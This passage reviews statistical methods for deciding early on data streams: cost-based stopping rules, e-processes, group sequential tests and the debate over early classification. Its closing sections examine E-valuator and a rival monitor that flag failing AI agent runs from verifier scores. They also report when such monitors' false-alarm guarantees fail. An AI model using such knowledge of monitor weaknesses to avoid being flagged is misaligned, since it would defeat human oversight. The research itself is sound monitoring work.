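Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons*, give the regression a firmer theoretical basis. In their method, FIRMBOUND, SPRT-TANDEM trained with the log-sum-exp loss estimates the likelihood ratios, and hence the class probabilities, at each step. A second model uses those probabilities to estimate the cost of continuing. It learns backwards from the last step, and its target for each training stream is the lower of the costs of deciding and continuing at the next step. Each target is noisy because it reflects only one possible future, but the regression averages over many streams with similar probabilities.

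FIRMBOUND uses the fact that the cost of continuing is a concave function of the class probabilities. For example, a thread with a 50% chance of being bad might come from one of two equally likely piles, in which 20% and 80% of threads are bad. Learning which pile it came from could only help, so the cost at 50% is at least the average of the costs at 20% and 80%. Convex function learning fits a curve made of straight pieces under this constraint, and it converges to the true cost as the data grow. Ebihara and colleagues prove that the method then approaches the lowest possible average cost, provided the network is large enough and the training succeeds. The fit took about ten hours on one graphics card for a simulated two-class problem. A Gaussian process, a more flexible regression without the same guarantee, took about 20 minutes and performed comparably.

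The experiments compared FIRMBOUND with the constant-threshold SPRT and four other early classifiers, including CALIMERA. They used simulated data with known ratios, the SiW face videos, the action datasets HMDB51 (51 classes) and UCF101 (now with all 101 classes), and the engine-noise recordings in FordA. FIRMBOUND achieved the lowest average cost and the best available trade-off between speed and accuracy. The clearest gain came on simulated streams whose log ratio swings back and forth before settling. A constant threshold low enough to allow quick decisions later is easily crossed by mistake during the early swings, while FIRMBOUND can require more evidence early and less near the deadline.

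Ebihara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always beat the ordinary SPRT, but it made decision times more predictable on every dataset. At the same average decision time, the variance fell from 2.87 to 1.97 on SiW and from 32.2 to 23.4 on FordA, but only from 199.3 to 195.4 on HMDB51. Predictable timing is useful at a biometric checkpoint, where a decision is worthless once the person has walked through.

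FIRMBOUND also has to be refitted for each delay penalty and deadline. *CC-AOS* (Yu, 2026) trains one model that takes both as inputs. The model satisfies some properties of the exact solution. For example, if at most h more items can arrive, raising the penalty per item by 1 can raise the lowest achievable cost by at most h. On FordA, at six combinations of penalty and deadline not seen in training, the model's average cost was 15.75% lower than that of convex function learning fitted separately to each combination, but it only tied with constant thresholds tuned for the same settings.

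### Learning the trigger by reinforcement

*Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025) treats stopping as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. The program can wait, which incurs the increase in delay cost, or decide, which incurs the cost of a mistake if the decision is wrong. Because the training streams are complete, Alert can simulate both actions at each of 20 checkpoints in every stream and learn from the results without live trial and error. A neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and Alert takes the action with the higher estimate. The estimate for waiting builds on the estimate for the best action one step later, so the network in effect approximates backward induction.

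The design allowed a controlled comparison on 30 datasets, with the same classifier and the same inputs for the learned trigger and the hand-built one. When the only input was the classifier's confidence group, the hand-built ECONOMY beat the learned version on almost 85% of the datasets at one typical ratio between the costs of errors and delay. The learned triggers caught up as they received more inputs. The best version, Alert⁺, combined the inputs of several earlier methods, including ECONOMY and CALIMERA, and adding the raw measurements did not improve it.

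Alert⁺ had the best average rank at most ratios of error cost to delay cost when missing the rarer class cost 100 times as much as the opposite mistake and the delay cost grew exponentially. It tended to decide later than its competitors, but its less costly mistakes made up for the delay. With equal error costs and a linear delay cost, however, Renault and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the triggers. They also caution that the gains may come partly from a different training objective and model rather than from reinforcement learning itself. These results give little reason to prefer Alert⁺ to a threshold when costs are simple.

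### When nobody knows the costs, or they change

All of these methods need prices, and few organisations can say what a minute of delay costs them, but a rough figure often suffices. In the three-post example, the same rule is best for any price per post up to about 3.8. If the user assumes a price of 3 and the true price is 5, the average cost is 40.7, about 2% above the achievable 39.8. A longer stream leaves more room for error, but near the optimum a slightly wrong rule generally costs only slightly more.

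Large changes in cost are a more serious problem. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where the balance between the costs of a premature alarm and a late one shifts with workload and available treatments. In a factory, rejecting a carbon-fibre part late may rule out recycling it, and the resulting cost depends on a defect that nobody has identified yet.

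They tested both situations on artificial series that each contain a digit-shaped pattern at a random position. The classifier stayed fixed and only the trigger could adapt. In one pair of experiments, the weight on errors relative to delay either fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.4 or drifted from 1 to 0.1 and back. In the other pair, the costs for some classes were random and occasionally very large. After each batch of streams, all the triggers except ECONOMY updated themselves from the costs they had incurred. ECONOMY needs no retraining, so it received only the most recent cost functions.

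When the balance between the costs of errors and delay drifted, ECONOMY, Alert and Deep-Calimera came closest to a reference threshold that was retrained at every step with the true costs. A plain threshold that averaged over its whole history failed to adapt, as did a bandit method, which tries several thresholds and favours the most successful. Versions of both that gradually discounted old results did much better, though this version of the threshold was slow to recover when the old costs returned. With random costs, Deep-Calimera did best and Alert came second, while ECONOMY fell back to the level of the thresholds because the last cost it received did not predict the next. But Deep-Calimera has to see the rest of each stream after deciding, which is impossible if the decision ends the stream, as when a moderator removes a thread. Every method took less than 9 milliseconds per batch of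 16 streams, including updates, so computing time is no obstacle.

These experiments show that a trigger can adapt to changing costs if it receives the cost of each decision as feedback. Such feedback is realistic for scrapped parts but much less so for a platform that never learns how much harm a rumour did. The experiments also used only one synthetic dataset.

In *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, Renault and Cornuéjols (2026) kept the costs of errors and delay fixed but changed the data. When the informative pattern moved gradually from the start of the series to the end, a separate classifier and trigger had an average cost of 0.31, even though both were updated along the way. A single network that learned both tasks together had an average cost of 0.16. They leave changing costs to future work, so it is still unclear which design works best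 when costs and data change together.

### No promise about errors

A rule that minimises cost does not guarantee a limit on any error rate. The best rule in the three-post example flags 21.6% of harmless threads and misses 35.2% of bad ones. If only one thread in ten is bad, the best rule is to clear every thread unread, because even after three flagged posts a thread is more likely to be harmless than bad. This rule has a false alarm rate of zero and a power of zero.

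Advocates reply that these error rates follow from the chosen costs. Achenchabe and colleagues argue that a method should ultimately be judged by its average cost to the user, and a user who is shocked by a rule that clears everything has probably set the cost of a miss too low. If harmless and bad threads are equally common, tripling the cost of a false alarm in the three-post example makes it best to flag only threads with three flagged posts. This lowers the false alarm rate from 21.6% to 2.7% and raises the miss rate from 35.2% to 78.4%. On this view, a 5% target also sets a cost implicitly.

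The reply is convincing when the same party bears the errors and the delay. It is weaker for a platform whose false alarms fall on the authors of harmless threads, because the platform may give their loss very little weight, while a cap on false alarms protects them regardless of that weight. Such a platform can still use a cost-minimising rule by calibrating the weight it gives to a false alarm. It would test a list of weights on held-out harmless threads with Learn-then-Test, from highest to lowest, and keep the last one that passes at 5%. Calibration then provides the cap, and the cost calculation determines how to use the permitted errors to minimise delay.

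## The case for a fixed horizon, and what continuous checking costs

Every rule so far allows a decision before the stream ends. But a moderator who will receive all 28 posts of a thread anyway could read them all and decide once. The case for waiting is strong if the delay does little harm.

### The most power that 28 items allow

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given amount of data and a given false alarm rate, the most powerful test flags the stream when the likelihood ratio of all the data exceeds a cutoff. In the running example, the ratio after 28 items rises with the number of flagged items, so flagging the stream if 13 or more items are flagged is such a test. The theorem also covers stopping rules with a horizon of 28, because all 28 items are enough to work out what the rule would have decided. No such rule with a false alarm rate of 4.9% or less can catch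 more than 95% of bad streams.

The fixed test also requires less knowledge, because the cutoff of 13 is best for every bad flag rate above 0.3, while an e-process needs a guess at the rate. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives figures for both advantages with 100 normally distributed observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The fixed test has a power of 91%, compared with 79% for a sequential likelihood-ratio test given the true effect and 47% for one that has to estimate the effect along the way.

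The table shows the same trade-off in the running example, calculated over all possible sequences. The fixed test uses curtailment, so it stops once 13 flagged items have arrived. The middle row shows a test with three planned looks, explained below.

| Rule | Harmless streams flagged by item 28 | Bad streams flagged by item 14 | By item 21 | By item 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, 13 of 28 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 52% | 95% |
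| Three planned looks | 5.0% | 28% | 69% | 95% |
| E-process, threshold 20 | 3.3% | 56% | 76% | 86% |

The e-process has nine points less power than the fixed-horizon test, but it stops sooner, after an average of 13 items on the bad streams it catches. To catch 95% of bad streams, it needs a horizon of 43 items, about one and a half times as long, though it still reads only 16 items of a bad stream on average. It has no rule for clearing a stream early, so it reads about 97% of harmless streams to the end. On a platform where nearly all threads are harmless, the longer horizon means more reading overall.

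Most of the lost power comes from the timing of the false alarms. As the section on calibration showed, lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.5 uses the whole 5% false-alarm allowance but raises the power only to 88%. With a threshold of 20, the e-process flags 2.1% of harmless streams in the first 14 items and another 1.2% in the next 14, so most of its false alarms occur while there is still little evidence.

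### A few planned looks

A *group sequential test* keeps the horizon but adds a few earlier looks, which share one error budget. Suppose the moderator looks after 14, 21 and 28 items and flags the thread if at least 10, 12 or 13 of them, respectively, are flagged. A harmless thread has a 0.17% chance of an alarm at the first look, a further 0.76% at the second and 4.06% at the third, for a total of 4.98%, compared with 4.91% for the fixed test alone.

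The early looks add few false alarms because their cutoffs are so strict. A harmless thread with 10 flagged posts out of 14 has an 84% chance of reaching 13 by the end, so most false alarms at the first look would have occurred at the last one anyway. The moderator still catches 28% of bad threads halfway through, with no loss of power.

The budget can be divided in other ways. McPherson's correction, which uses the same 1.07% threshold at each of ten looks, corresponds to a design named after Stuart Pocock. It makes early stopping easier but requires a stricter threshold at the last look. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires very strong evidence early and uses close to the ordinary threshold at the last look. In *alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, the user chooses a function that sets how much of the budget is available by each point in the stream. The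 looks can then come at any time, and the share for a skipped look remains available later.

These designs need a known horizon. If the stream ends early, part of the budget goes unused, and if the user continues past the horizon, the false alarm rate exceeds its target.

### How much power continuous checking costs

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares group sequential tests with always-valid methods, which are based on e-processes, in simulated A/B tests. Each experiment had 500 users in each of two groups, normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and a one-sided 5% test. Each setting had 100,000 repetitions. A single test at the end would have about 94% power. The table gives the power of the sequential methods. The mixture SPRT averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible effects, GAVI is a generalisation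 of it, and the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the looks.

| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | Look after every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, cubic spending | 93% | 93% | not feasible |
| Group sequential, quadratic spending | 90% | 89% | not feasible |
| Mixture SPRT, tuned to the true effect | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| GAVI, tuned to the true sample size | 72% | 74% | 76% |
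| Bonferroni correction | 75% | 62% | 40% |

With 14 looks, even the crude Bonferroni correction had more power than the always-valid methods. Those methods flagged only about 1% of null experiments, compared with the 5% allowed, partly because their guarantee also covers all the other times someone could have looked.

The group sequential tests did worse when the planned sample size was wrong. With 750 users planned per group and only 500 arriving, power fell to 83% with quadratic spending and 72% with cubic spending. Planning for too few users raised the false positive rate to 7–8%. The always-valid methods kept their error guarantee however they were tuned, though GAVI's power fell to between 57% and 63% when it was tuned for 10 users per group.

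Spotify uses group sequential tests, so the comparison supports a choice it had already made, and a simulation with a known horizon favours that choice. But the comparison's code is public, and a team at the fashion retailer Zalando reran it in *YEAST* (Kurennoy, Dodin and colleagues, 2024). They checked after every observation and obtained similar results for the always-valid methods, with a power of 73–76% for the mixture SPRT and 75–76% for GAVI. They were promoting their own method, which reached 92%.

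Their method fixes the horizon N and raises an alarm when the running total of the differences between the groups crosses a constant line. If there is no effect, a total that has just reached the line is about as likely to rise as to fall. About half of the totals that ever cross the line therefore end above it, so the chance of crossing is at most about twice the chance of ending above it. A 5% test can use a line that the final total exceeds 2.5% of the time, which is 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645. Unlimited checking up to a known horizon therefore lowers power by about two points, from 94% to 92%.

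At an effect of 0.2, the extra power did not delay stopping. The constant line saved 39% of the observations on average, and the always-valid methods saved 34–41%. At 0.4, where every method has almost full power, the constant line saved 69% and the always-valid methods 74–82%. The always-valid methods therefore stop sooner when the effect is large, which may be when speed matters most.

The academic evidence for a fixed horizon comes from researchers who had reason to favour anytime-valid testing. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) develops an anytime-valid test for survival data and compares it with standard designs. To detect a 30% reduction in the risk of death or another event with 80% power, a fixed test needs 195 events. With ten looks, an O'Brien–Fleming design needs a maximum of 205 and a Pocock design 245. The anytime-valid test needed a larger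 maximum than the fixed test or the O'Brien–Fleming design, though its average was about the same as the fixed test's 195 or lower. The paper reports that the exact version of its test always needed more events than O'Brien–Fleming.

An anytime-valid test can continue after the point where an O'Brien–Fleming design takes its last look. With 80% power, the O'Brien–Fleming design has a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size it was planned for. In simulated trials with a real effect, extended to 500 events, the anytime-valid test detected the effect in all but one. An anytime-valid test also helps when the planner has underestimated the effect. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a fixed test that needs 2,676 observations to detect an effect of 0.16. When the true effect was 0.32, the anytime-valid test stopped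 substantially sooner.

A version of Wald's test with a horizon also clears harmless streams early. Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya (*A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, 2018) use Wald's thresholds until the data run out, then apply a final cutoff that uses the rest of the error budget. Their test had only one or two percentage points less power than the fixed test, whereas an older truncated SPRT had 74% power compared with the fixed test's 80%. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, their test used on average about 80% of the fixed sample when there was an effect and less than half when there was none. It also used slightly less data on average than a group sequential test with five looks. For a moderator whose threads are mostly harmless, the saving when there is no effect matters most.

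Checking often loses fairly little power if the horizon is known. An e-process loses power mostly because it leaves the horizon open.

### Stopping when the final verdict is predictable

Koning and van Meer argue that a test can be anytime-valid without losing any power at the horizon. Their method tracks the probability that the fixed test will end in an alarm, given the items so far and assuming that the stream is harmless:

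$$Q_n=P_{\text{harmless}}\big(\text{the fixed test flags at item }N \,\big|\, \text{first } n \text{ items}\big)$$

Before the first item, Q is the fixed test's false alarm rate, 4.9% in the running example. In a harmless stream, its expected next value always equals its present value, like the bettor's wealth in a fair game, so it averages 4.9% when checking stops, whatever the stopping rule. At item 28, Q is 1 if the fixed test flags the stream and 0 if it does not, so the final verdict matches the fixed test's.

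If six of the first seven posts are flagged, the likelihood ratio is 36.6, which is enough for the e-process to raise an alarm. But the fixed test still needs at least seven flagged posts out of the next 21. A harmless thread produces that many 45% of the time, so Q is 0.45. If all of the first seven posts were flagged, Q would still be only 0.64.

If the author deletes the thread now, the moderator has a value of 0.45 but no verdict. Koning and van Meer suggest using this value as the permitted false alarm rate of a follow-up test. If the author restores the thread, the moderator can flag the thread when at least two of the next four posts are flagged, which happens in 35% of harmless cases. The overall false alarm rate stays below 5%. Their method preserves the fixed test's power, but it does not provide early alarms without a tradeoff.

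They also prove that every anytime-valid test that cannot be improved on is a running prediction of some final test's result. This includes the e-process built on the likelihood ratio, which for independent items corresponds to a fixed test with a tiny false alarm rate and a very long horizon. Choosing between it and the 28-item test therefore amounts to choosing a horizon.

In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) turn the prediction into a stopping rule, an idea that Lan and others first proposed in 1982 as *stochastic curtailment*. The rule raises the alarm as soon as Q reaches a threshold γ, such as 0.95. To allow for the early alarms, they tighten the final test from 5% to 4.75%. In a harmless stream, Q then starts at 4.75% and, by Ville's inequality, reaches 95% with probability at most 4.75/95 = 5%. That bound is slightly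 too cautious, and in one example they used simulation to lower γ to 0.88.

The rule needs a planned horizon and a null distribution that the user knows or can simulate, but no likelihood for the alternative. When a quantity such as the variance is unknown, Holmes and Walker plug in its current estimate and find the threshold by simulation. For a learned classifier, the assumption about the null is the hardest to meet. If harmless items are near-copies of one another, or if their true flag rate is 0.4 instead of the assumed 0.3, the rule's predictions are too confident and the error guarantee fails.

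With 500 observations and a power of 90%, tightening the final test lowers power by about half a percentage point, and increasing the maximum to 509 observations restores it. When the effect is real, the rule stops after 400 observations on average, 20% fewer. When there is no effect, it nearly always runs to the end. Holmes and Walker also replayed a real trial of aspirin after stroke, with 19,397 patients. The rule would have stopped after 7 of the 15 months they analysed and led to the same conclusion as the full data.

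Their comparison with e-processes is less fair. At an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, they report a power of 0.90 for the fixed test, 0.91 for their rule with a maximum of 510 observations, and 0.44 for an e-process. The e-process they describe spreads its bets over effects in both directions, most of them several times larger than 0.13. One designed for the true effect would have a power of about 0.80 and would stop after about 240 observations in streams where it detects the effect.

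Lowering γ to 0.1 gives almost the same result, with a power of 82% and a mean stopping time of 244. The two approaches are therefore closer than they appear from the headline figures. As γ falls, the method goes from keeping the fixed test's power and stopping late to stopping as early as an e-process with roughly the same power.

### Is early classification meaningful at all?

These results assume that the start of a stream contains evidence about its class. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, argue that in practice it often doesn't. They doubt that any of the dozens of published early-classification methods could work in a real setting.

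Their main example is a program that listens for the spoken words "cat" and "dog". Trained only on recordings of these two words, it can recognise either from its first sound. In real speech, it would also react to "cattle", "catechism" and "dogmatic". Wu and colleagues call this the prefix problem. The inclusion problem is that part of the target pattern can be common on its own, as "light" and "paper" are for a program that listens for "lightweight" and "paperweight". The homophone problem is that unrelated events can have the same shape, as "flower" and "flour" do. To show that measurements have homophones too, they searched other data for shapes similar to two recordings of hand movements from the popular GunPoint dataset. They found closer matches to each recording in eye movements, insect behaviour and a smoothed random walk than in the other recording from its class.

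Waiting for more data would resolve many of these cases, but Wu and colleagues point out that an early alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it at once. An alarm that the program may have to take back is either harmful or pointless.

Some researchers argue that many benchmark results depend on how the data was prepared. In the GunPoint dataset, actors performed each movement in time with a metronome and then rested, so the last second or two of most recordings contains no information. A classifier that skips this part therefore appears to make impressively early decisions.

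Many benchmarks also normalise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which depend on values that have not yet arrived. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, 2, 3, 10 have the same first three values, but after normalisation these become −1.41, 0, 1.41 in the first series and −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 in the second. A classifier given only these three normalised values can therefore use them to predict the jump at the end of the second series.

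### False alarms when bad streams are rare

The objection about false alarms holds partly because bad threads are rare. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 threads, of which 100 are bad. With a threshold of 20, the e-process catches about 86 bad threads by item 28 and flags about 3,270 harmless ones, or about 38 false alarms for each true one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where a fault costs $1,000 to clean up and a preventive adjustment costs $200. A true alarm saves $800, which pays for four false ones. (They write five, which leaves out the $200 spent on the true alarm.) At 38 false alarms for each true one, the plant would be better off without the detector.

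Waiting until the end does not solve this problem. The fixed test catches 95 bad threads and flags about 4,900 harmless ones, or 52 false alarms for each true one. For one alarm in five to be true, the evidence must be stronger, with a likelihood ratio of about 250 at the alarm. After 28 items, that means at least 17 flagged ones. With that cutoff, the platform catches 55 of the 100 bad threads and flags 73 harmless ones. An e-process also needs a higher threshold, and a bad stream takes about 29 items on average to reach 250. When bad streams are rare, there is therefore much less room for stopping early, even if every item is informative.

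Early classifiers do even worse on streams without a clear beginning. When Wu and colleagues placed GunPoint recordings between long stretches of random walk, a published early classifier produced thousands of false positives for each true positive.

### The reply

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues replied directly in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), a year after proposing the cost-based methods described in the previous section.

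One answer to the problem of look-alike openings is that a system learns from its training data when to wait. If "cat" often turns into "cattle" in those data, the system will not decide on the first syllable. The opening is equally probable under both words, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 until they diverge. This answer is right if the training data contain "cattle". But the examples that Wu and colleagues criticise come from datasets that contain only the target classes, so a system trained on them cannot learn to wait until it can rule out look-alikes from other classes.

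They also regard the examples as hand-picked, and note that people and animals have to act on incomplete information all the time. An animal has to flee before a leopard is fully visible. This shows that deciding early can be worthwhile, but not that the published methods do it well.

Wu and colleagues mocked a system that classifies a heartbeat 0.18 seconds early, because no doctor could use the extra time. Achenchabe and colleagues reply that the cost of delay is close to zero there, so a cost-based method would wait for the whole heartbeat. A short lead does matter in other cases, such as when a power company has to start a plant half an hour ahead to meet a peak in demand. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since Wu and colleagues also ask for explicit costs of false alarms and misses.

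They accept that normalisation leaks information about the future and casts doubt on some published accuracies, and they recommend dropping the affected benchmark datasets. But they say many methods, including their own, do not depend on normalisation. On uninformative endings, they say the goal is to lower the combined cost of errors and delay, not to show how little of a series is needed, and that a fair comparison uses the same classifier for every stopping rule.

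Wu and colleagues also found that a few minutes of inspecting the data were enough to see that a shorter template recognised dustbathing in chickens as well as a longer one. Achenchabe and colleagues answer that such inspection does not guarantee quality or minimise any stated cost function. Their method does most of its computation during training and needs little more when in use.

The absence of known applications is a harder objection to answer. One explanation offered is that companies keep such systems confidential or are still developing them, but outsiders cannot check this.

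Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides addressing different problems. Achenchabe and colleagues define the task as labelling a whole series with a beginning and an end, and they leave continuous data streams to future work. Their definition covers a discussion thread or a phone call but not a microphone that is always on, and most of the false alarms that Wu and colleagues describe arise with continuous input of that kind.

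Later work has settled some of this. The 2024 survey by Renault and colleagues uses explicit costs as its criterion, as both sides had asked, and researchers have tested the normalisation problem on benchmarks. Open-ended streams have received less attention, although a classifier cannot rely on alignment in the synthetic series that Renault and colleagues used in 2026. Hsu and Shekhar's test for streams that turn bad partway through limits how often false alarms occur on average, but it assumes independent items. The cost-based studies in the previous section assumed their costs, and they do not provide the public data Wu and colleagues had asked for, from a real task in which an early alarm is worth its cost.

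## Whether error guarantees survive learned scores and changing data

In the running example, the moderator knows how often the detector flags items in harmless and bad streams. With a learned classifier, he can only estimate the likelihood ratio, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms to 5% at a threshold of 20 only if the running ratio is an e-process. Sadhuka and colleagues keep the estimated ratio and calibrate its threshold on held-out streams. But Schirmer and colleagues find that a calibrated threshold on the classifier's raw score does about as well, which would make the ratio unnecessary. Both approaches assume that future harmless streams resemble the calibration streams.

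### How small errors compound

If each item's estimated ratio in the running example is 3% too high, a flagged item multiplies the cumulative ratio by 2.06 instead of 2, and an unflagged one by 0.589 instead of 0.571. In a harmless stream, the expected multiplier is then 1.03 instead of 1, so the expected cumulative ratio grows to 2.3 after 28 items, 19 after 100 and about 3,900 after 280.

Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, derive what this does to the false alarm rate. If the expected multiplier at item t is at most 1 + ε_t in a harmless stream, whatever came before, then

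$$P(\text{false alarm by item }N)\;\le\;\alpha\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1+\varepsilon_t)$$

The full version of the bound adds the probability that the estimate's error exceeds ε_t. With a 5% target and an estimation error of 3% per item, the bound is 11.4% after 28 items. After 102 items it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The bound describes the worst case. A calculation over all possible sequences shows that the false alarm rate in the running example rises only from 3.3% to 4.8% by item 28, and it stays below 8% no matter how long the stream runs. On a log scale, the correct ratio falls by 0.184 per item in a harmless stream, and the error adds back only 0.030.

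A weaker detector tolerates much less estimation error. If it flags 35% of items in bad streams and 30% in harmless ones, the natural logarithm of the correct ratio falls by an average of only 0.006 per item in a harmless stream. With the same 3% error, it rises by 0.024 per item instead. A harmless stream then reaches the threshold of 20 after about 125 items on average, and every harmless stream that runs long enough ends in a false alarm. The damage from estimation error depends on how much evidence each item provides. A single video frame or word of text usually provides little, and streams contain hundreds of them.

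Estimation errors weaken a guarantee less if they shrink as data arrive. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues study tests of whether one measurement, such as a gene mutation, helps to predict an outcome once the other measurements are known. They refit their models on each new batch of labelled data, and in a simple linear case the error after n examples is proportional to 1/n². An error that starts at 3% and shrinks at this rate raises a 5% bound on false alarms only to about 5.3%. In their experiment on drug resistance in HIV, no test raised an alarm for the mutation used as the null case, though one mutation is little evidence. A classifier with fixed weights does not benefit in this way, because more data do not improve its estimates.

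### An exact e-process from an inexact score

One way to keep Ville's threshold is to compare each new item with fresh harmless ones. Forré and Brenner (2026), in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, take any positive score h, draw K new items from the harmless class and compute

$$E=\frac{h(x)}{\frac{1}{K+1}\big(h(x)+h(z_1)+\dots+h(z_K)\big)}$$

Here x is the new item and the z's are the fresh harmless ones. If x is also harmless, all K + 1 items come from the same distribution, so each contributes the same share of the total score on average. The expected value of E is then exactly 1, however bad the score is. Suppose a moderator draws four harmless items, and both the new item and one of the four are flagged. With scores of 2 for flagged items and 4/7 for unflagged ones, E is 1.75, slightly below the true ratio of 2. If every score is 3% too high, E doesn't change.

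The product of these values over the stream is a test martingale, so a threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5%. A bad score makes the test slower but doesn't raise this limit. However, the proof requires independent items and new harmless samples at every step. Forré and Brenner have particle physics in mind, where simulators can produce as many events as the test requires. For posts that reply to one another, the new samples would have to be harmless replies to the same thread. Chen and colleagues describe a related method, SLICE, with an extension that simulates new items from a shared history. A moderation platform has no simulator of harmless discussions, and errors in an imperfect simulator would also affect any guarantee based on it.

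### E-valuator

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitors AI agents. After each step of a task, a second model, called the verifier, scores the agent's work so far. The null class is the set of runs that will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

E-valuator uses half of the labelled runs to fit a separate logistic regression for each step. Each regression uses all the scores up to that step to estimate the probability that the run will succeed, which E-valuator converts into a likelihood ratio of failure against success. It then sets the threshold by applying the binomial rule to the successful runs in the other half.

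Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro), with one agent and one verifier for each dataset. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools such as a search engine, and the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their probability of success after each call. The third agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step, and its verifier was a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits.

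The table shows the results on HotpotQA, where the target was a false alarm rate of at most 40%. The randomised Ville method applies the usual Ville threshold to the same estimated ratio until the last step, then lowers the threshold by a random factor, which uses up some of the slack in Ville's inequality.

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, stopping when it falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
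| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Few operators would accept a 40% target, so these figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting performance in practice. E-valuator had the highest power among the methods that met the target. The randomised Ville threshold missed it by only one percentage point on this dataset, but it missed its targets on four of the six datasets. E-valuator is conservative partly because its binomial rule used a 36% target and reserved the other four percentage points for the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

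Sadhuka and colleagues also adjusted the verifier's scores so that, for example, about 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 succeed. This did not control false alarms either. In their example, 99% of runs have a score of 0.005, the other 1% have a score of 0.5, and both scores are accurate probabilities. Stopping every run with a score below 0.01 gives a false alarm rate of about 50%, rather than the 1% that the threshold might suggest, because the low-scoring runs are so numerous that they contain about half of all the successes.

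E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner. On MATH with a 30% target, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. At one setting, the agent used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens and got 49% of the problems right, compared with 57% when every run finished. Thresholds on the verifier's raw, adjusted or calibrated score used more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

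This saving is less impressive when compared with skipping problems at random. Skipping 16% of them would also save about 16% of the tokens and keep 84% of the correct answers, while E-valuator kept 86%. E-valuator's best result was on one dataset, where it kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Random skipping would keep 80% of the accuracy with the same number of tokens.

### A single threshold on the raw score

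Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with their own monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold. They ran their monitor with the average and high-probability versions of that threshold, and E-valuator with the calibrated threshold and with Ville's threshold of 1/α. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

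In one experiment, two language models attempted problems from MATH, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of them right while Mistral-7B got 26%. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step. The other experiments tested for harmful output in FineHarm, a set of single exchanges that the verifier scored token by token, and in conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers.

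On MATH, the high-probability threshold on the raw score had about the same power as the calibrated E-valuator. The raw-score thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, while both versions of E-valuator flagged them much later. Part of this difference may arise because the mean delay counts only the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late has a longer mean delay.

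The plain Ville version had the highest power at low targets, but on Mistral its false alarm rate exceeded the target at both 5% and 10%. All the other monitors kept their guarantees. Schirmer and colleagues do not explain the failure on Mistral, but the share of correct answers is a plausible cause. When only 26% of runs succeed, a ratio of 20 means that the classifier gives the run a 1.7% chance of success. If the true chance is 3.4%, the ratio should be only about 10. When 90% of runs succeed, a ratio of 20 corresponds to a 31% chance of success, and the same error of 1.7 percentage points changes the ratio by less than a tenth. Mistral also had fewer successful runs for the classifier to learn from.

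### Why the two studies differ

The studies found that Ville's threshold is unreliable when the ratio is estimated, and that calibration on whole streams restores control of false alarms. Their results differ on how useful the ratio is. On HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. Schirmer and colleagues tested nearly the same pair of methods and found them about equal in power, with the raw score quicker. The results may differ mainly because the verifiers differed, though each team was also presenting the method that did well in its own comparison.

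If the verifier's score s were the exact probability of success given everything so far, the likelihood ratio would be (1 − s)/s multiplied by the prior odds of success. A lower score would always mean a higher ratio, so a threshold on either would lead to the same decisions. E-valuator could not improve on the raw score, and it would use half of the calibration data to learn an unnecessary conversion.

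The ratio helps when each score leaves out some of the earlier evidence. Suppose eight mildly bad scores each independently favour failure by a factor of 1.5. Together they give a ratio of 25.6, enough for an alarm at 20. A threshold on the raw score depends only on the worst of the eight, so it treats this run like one with a single mildly bad score.

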